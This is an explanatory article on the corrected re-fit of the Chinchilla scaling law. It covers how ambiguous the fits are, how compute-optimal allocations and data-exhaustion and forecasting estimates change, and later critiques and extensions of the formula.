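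A change of variables makes the bounds quick to compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei replace A with the value of the parameter term for the smallest model in the data, and α with e^−α, and do the same for B and β. Raising any of the five variables then never lowers the predicted loss of a training run. The lowest and highest predictions for a run are therefore at two opposite corners of the box, and every fit in the box has an error on that run at least as large as the distance from the observed loss to the interval between those predictions.

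The paper doesn't separate the effect of loose tolerances from that of poorly placed starting points. More starting points usually led to lower errors, which suggests that placement matters. But on the runs from Meta's Llama 3 report, a grid of 32 starting points gave lower errors than a grid of 3,125.

Better optimization would solve only part of the problem, because quite different values can fit the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for many models that explain the same data. They found a 14- to 146-fold disagreement about compute on real data, but this reflects poor optimization as well as ambiguity, since a poor grid search produces a fit that alternatives can match more easily. Those factors are also lower bounds, because the search for the most extreme fits was local.

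To isolate the ambiguity, the researchers made up a dataset of ten points with 2 percent noise and fitted a simpler law with three parameters. Two fits disagreed about the required compute by a factor of 75, even though their errors differed by less than 0.12 percent and both were certified as within 1 percent of the minimum. The researchers had designed the data so that more than one law would fit well, so real runs may be less ambiguous. They could not certify fits of the five-parameter law to real data in the same way because the calculation at the necessary precision exceeded their computing budget. It is therefore unknown how much of the disagreement on real data would remain with perfect optimization.

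## What does the corrected fit change for training and scaling projections?

The original and corrected laws predict nearly the same losses within the range of DeepMind's runs. But the largest run in the reconstructed dataset used only about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and developers apply the law to much bigger compute budgets. Chinchilla used 45 times as much compute as that run, and at its budget the two laws already give quite different optimal models.

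### The best model for a given budget

Putting each law's unrounded values into the formulas for the optimum gives these allocations:

| Training compute | | Original law | Corrected law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | Parameters | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| | Tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| | Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Parameters | 424 billion | 1.02 trillion |
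| | Tokens | 39 trillion | 16 trillion |
| | Tokens per parameter | 93 | 16 |

The gap widens with scale because each tenfold increase in compute raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters by 22 percent under the original law and lowers it by 6 percent under the corrected one. The single figure that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the original law, about 70 tokens per parameter, corresponds to a budget of roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

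If the corrected law is right, a developer who follows the original one with a budget of 10^26 FLOP would waste about 23 percent of that compute. The model's loss would be only 0.003 above the lowest possible for that budget, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that a well-allocated run could match it with 77 percent of the compute. At Chinchilla's budget, the original law would waste 11 percent.

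The error in the original fit is likely to have affected few developers. The rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla model, which DeepMind sized using Approaches 1 and 2, so developers who copied that ratio never used the faulty coefficients from Approach 3. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected law gives an optimal model size within 5 percent of the one DeepMind built.

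The corrected law's optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is much less certain for larger runs. At 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40. The range is wide, but the loss changes slowly near the optimum. If the best ratio is 16, training at 40 wastes about 7 percent of the compute and training at 4 wastes about 16 percent. Even 7 percent of a run that size is enough compute for many small experiments.

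### How much is left to gain

The correction also changes how the predicted loss splits into its parts. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded values give:

| | Original law | Corrected law |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

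For Chinchilla, the corrected fit barely changes the parameter term of the loss but cuts the data term by almost half. Unlimited data would therefore improve the model about as much as unlimited parameters would, whereas under the original law data would have helped far more. Going from Chinchilla to the best model at 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.09 under the corrected law, compared with 0.13 under the original.

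The corrected fit weakens a well-known argument about data. In the blog post *chinchilla's wild implications*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used DeepMind's fitted values to argue that developers might be running out of text to train on. Under the corrected law, models of Gopher's generation were still short of data. For Gopher, the data term is 2.6 times the parameter term, down from 4.1 times under the original law. But the original law overstated how much data later models would need.

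*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. A compute-optimal run would need that many tokens at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP under the original law and about 4 × 10^28 under the corrected one, so developers could use ten times as much compute before reaching the limit. That difference doesn't translate directly into a date. Villalobos and colleagues expected models to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers train them well past the compute-optimal point, as many do.

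The higher irreducible loss also affects projections of where loss levels off. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a 2022 blog post, pointed out that loss would eventually level off under the Chinchilla law, whereas Kaplan's pure power law has no floor. The post uses the old floor of 1.69, though a reader's comment links to the re-fit. Raising the floor to 1.82 strengthens the post's point because loss starts to level off sooner.

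Epoch AI's own bound on the compute needed to automate research is much more sensitive to the correction. Its Direct Approach estimates how much compute would bring a model's loss close to the irreducible loss, so the bound depends heavily on how fast the reducible part shrinks. To get within 0.01 of the irreducible loss, for example, a compute-optimal model would need about 3 × 10^32 FLOP under the original law but only 3 × 10^30 under the corrected one, which lowers the bound by a factor of 100. Epoch AI's alternative fit, which includes the five outlier runs, lowers it by roughly another factor of 15.

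In their summary of the re-fit, Besiroglu and colleagues listed several works that had used the old values, including this bound, nostalgebraist's post and estimates of the carbon footprint of training. They said many of the results may need revising but gave no recalculated figures. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls its inputs "illustrative and highly speculative guesses", partly because the Chinchilla law describes models trained on internet text, not scientific work. A hundredfold shift may be smaller than the other uncertainties in such a forecast, but it moves the forecast in only one direction, towards less compute.

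### Smaller models and the cost of serving them

The correction also changes how much extra compute it takes to train a smaller model for longer, which developers do to make the model cheaper to use. Under the corrected law, a model half the compute-optimal size needs 2.5 times the tokens and 26 percent more training compute to reach the same loss, compared with 21 percent more compute under the original law. These percentages depend only on α and β, so they are the same at every compute budget.

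The corrected law makes it slightly harder to compensate for a smaller model with more data, because the parameter term is a larger share of the reducible loss at the optimum (51 percent instead of 46). Halving the model therefore adds more loss for the extra data to offset. Under the corrected law, a model with less than about 15 percent of the compute-optimal model's parameters cannot match its loss with any amount of data. Under the original law, that limit is about 10 percent.

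Soon after the re-fit, the blog Educating Silicon tabulated these trade-offs and applied the table to Meta's Llama 3 70B. It concluded that the model should perform like a compute-optimal one of about 260 billion parameters and had taken about three times the compute. Both figures are too high, because the blog looked up the ratio of tokens to parameters in a column that lists total tokens. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives an equivalent of about 186 billion parameters and 72 percent extra compute. The original law would have put the extra at just 10 percent, which made very long training seem to need little extra compute. These figures are only rough guides, because Meta used different data.

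Sardana and colleagues give the example of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model expected to handle 10 trillion tokens of use. They estimate that replacing it with a smaller model saves 28 percent, and the unrounded original values give about 27 percent. Under the corrected law, the saving rises to 43 percent, with a model of 11.7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

The saving grows because the corrected fit calls for training the 30-billion-parameter model on 0.58 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion. Training then takes less compute, so running the model accounts for 85 percent of the total instead of 67 percent, which strengthens the case for smaller models. The target loss differs between the two laws, so this compares their advice for a model of a given size, not of a given quality.

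Sardana and colleagues kept DeepMind's coefficients in the version they published at a conference in July 2024, though it cites the Epoch AI paper as one of several works that had replicated the scaling laws. They also added a more direct test, training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They found that the loss kept falling even at the highest ratios.

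They also fitted the parametric law to their own runs. Using only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got α = 0.08, β = 0.13 and an irreducible loss of 0.17. Using all the runs raised these to 0.18, 0.24 and 1.45. Fits to the shorter runs overestimated how much extra data would help in the longer ones, and none of the fits matched the smallest model's long runs well. The 43 percent saving requires training on about 200 tokens per parameter, so it may be overestimated for the same reason.

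### How far can the corrected law be trusted?

Later work has made the corrected law's agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 less reassuring, starting with Approach 2.

Approach 2 fits parabolas to curves that, under the parametric law, aren't parabolas. Unless α equals β, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, which pulls the fitted minimum away from the true one. Czech and colleagues showed that this error appears even in noise-free data. If the range of model sizes is centred on the optimum, the shift is the same at every budget, so the estimated exponent is right but the estimated model sizes are all off by the same factor.

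That error alone is small. Czech and colleagues generated data from DeepMind's published law and used Approach 2 to predict the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP. The prediction was 0.3 percent too low when model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1 percent too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Under the corrected law, α and β are nearly equal, so the error would be even smaller.

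Poorly centred experiments cause larger errors. Researchers have to choose which model sizes to train before they know the best one, and if their guesses drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the Chinchilla paper's published curves. On the reconstructed runs, they found that following Approach 2 at about Chinchilla's budget would waste 37.9 percent of the compute, judged by a fit of the parametric law to the same data. Removing badly centred points and budgets with too little curvature cut this to 12.5 percent.

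Those percentages are calculated relative to the parametric law, so they measure how much the two methods disagree, and we can't tell from them which one is wrong. The two methods therefore don't automatically agree on these runs. Approach 1, which this criticism doesn't cover, still supports the corrected exponent.

The choice of runs and error measure also affects the results. To check their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the parametric law to 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. Depending on the error measure, the irreducible loss was between 1.83 and 1.91 and the exponent *a* was between 0.557 and 0.567. At Chinchilla's budget, these fits imply only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter.

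Epoch AI's fit to all 245 runs also implies about 6 tokens per parameter, falling to 3 at 10^26 FLOP. (The paper's appendix gives 25.6 for this fit, which doesn't follow from the listed estimates.) So how closely the corrected law matches the 20-token rule depends on which runs go into the fit. If the best ratio really were 6, Chinchilla would have wasted about 13 percent of its compute, too little to detect by comparing it with Gopher, which it outperformed.

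Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) question the formula itself in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They left out the same five runs as Epoch AI and got almost the same values for the formula's five parameters. They then compared the formula with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from those of similar runs. Both are flexible methods that assume no particular equation. The researchers fitted each method to 80 percent of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. The flexible methods' average squared error on the held-out runs was nearly half the formula's.

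Barkeshli and colleagues recommend dropping the formula for this reason. Their results still support the corrected law on allocation, though. The neural network gave exponents of 0.482 for model size and 0.504 for data, compared with 0.513 and 0.487 from the formula, so parameters and tokens grow at similar rates either way. The random splits also tested predictions only within the range of the existing runs. A flexible method has little data to constrain it at budgets thousands of times larger, where people most want to use a scaling law.

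Videau and colleagues kept the formula but added one number, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. A value below 1 means that extra data helps large models more than small ones. The rule for the best allocation keeps the same form, but its fitted values change, so the recommended allocation can change too. On Farseer, a public collection of about 400 training runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters under the new law falls as compute grows. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP it is between 20 and 40, while the Chinchilla law fitted to the same runs gives about 380. On the team's own runs, however, the new law's ratio rises with compute.

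The extra number makes little difference on the Chinchilla runs. The average error on randomly held-out runs was 0.61 percent with it and 0.63 percent without. It improved predictions for the longest training runs but slightly worsened those for the largest models. So the original dataset gives little reason to abandon the simpler formula, though the Farseer results show that it can be badly wrong elsewhere.

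Applying coefficients fitted on one dataset to another can mislead as much as choosing the wrong formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers with too little text to favour smaller models and more passes over the data. They trained on a web dataset called C4, but took the base of their law from points read off DeepMind's C4 plots. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that this base explained only 71 percent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's 29 runs with no repeated data. Re-fitting the base to those runs raised the figure to 98.9 percent.

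Muennighoff and colleagues had added a correction that reduces the value of extra parameters when a model is large for its data. Lovelace and colleagues found that it mostly compensated for errors in the base. With the re-fitted base, the correction nearly vanished and the advice reversed, favoring larger models trained with fewer passes over the data. The optimizer fault did not cause this. Both teams had used C4, but they processed the text and trained their models differently.

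Lovelace and colleagues also tested the new advice by training models, using their own scaling law with an explicit penalty for repetition. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimum under their law was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data, compared with 950 million parameters and seven passes under Muennighoff's. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one.
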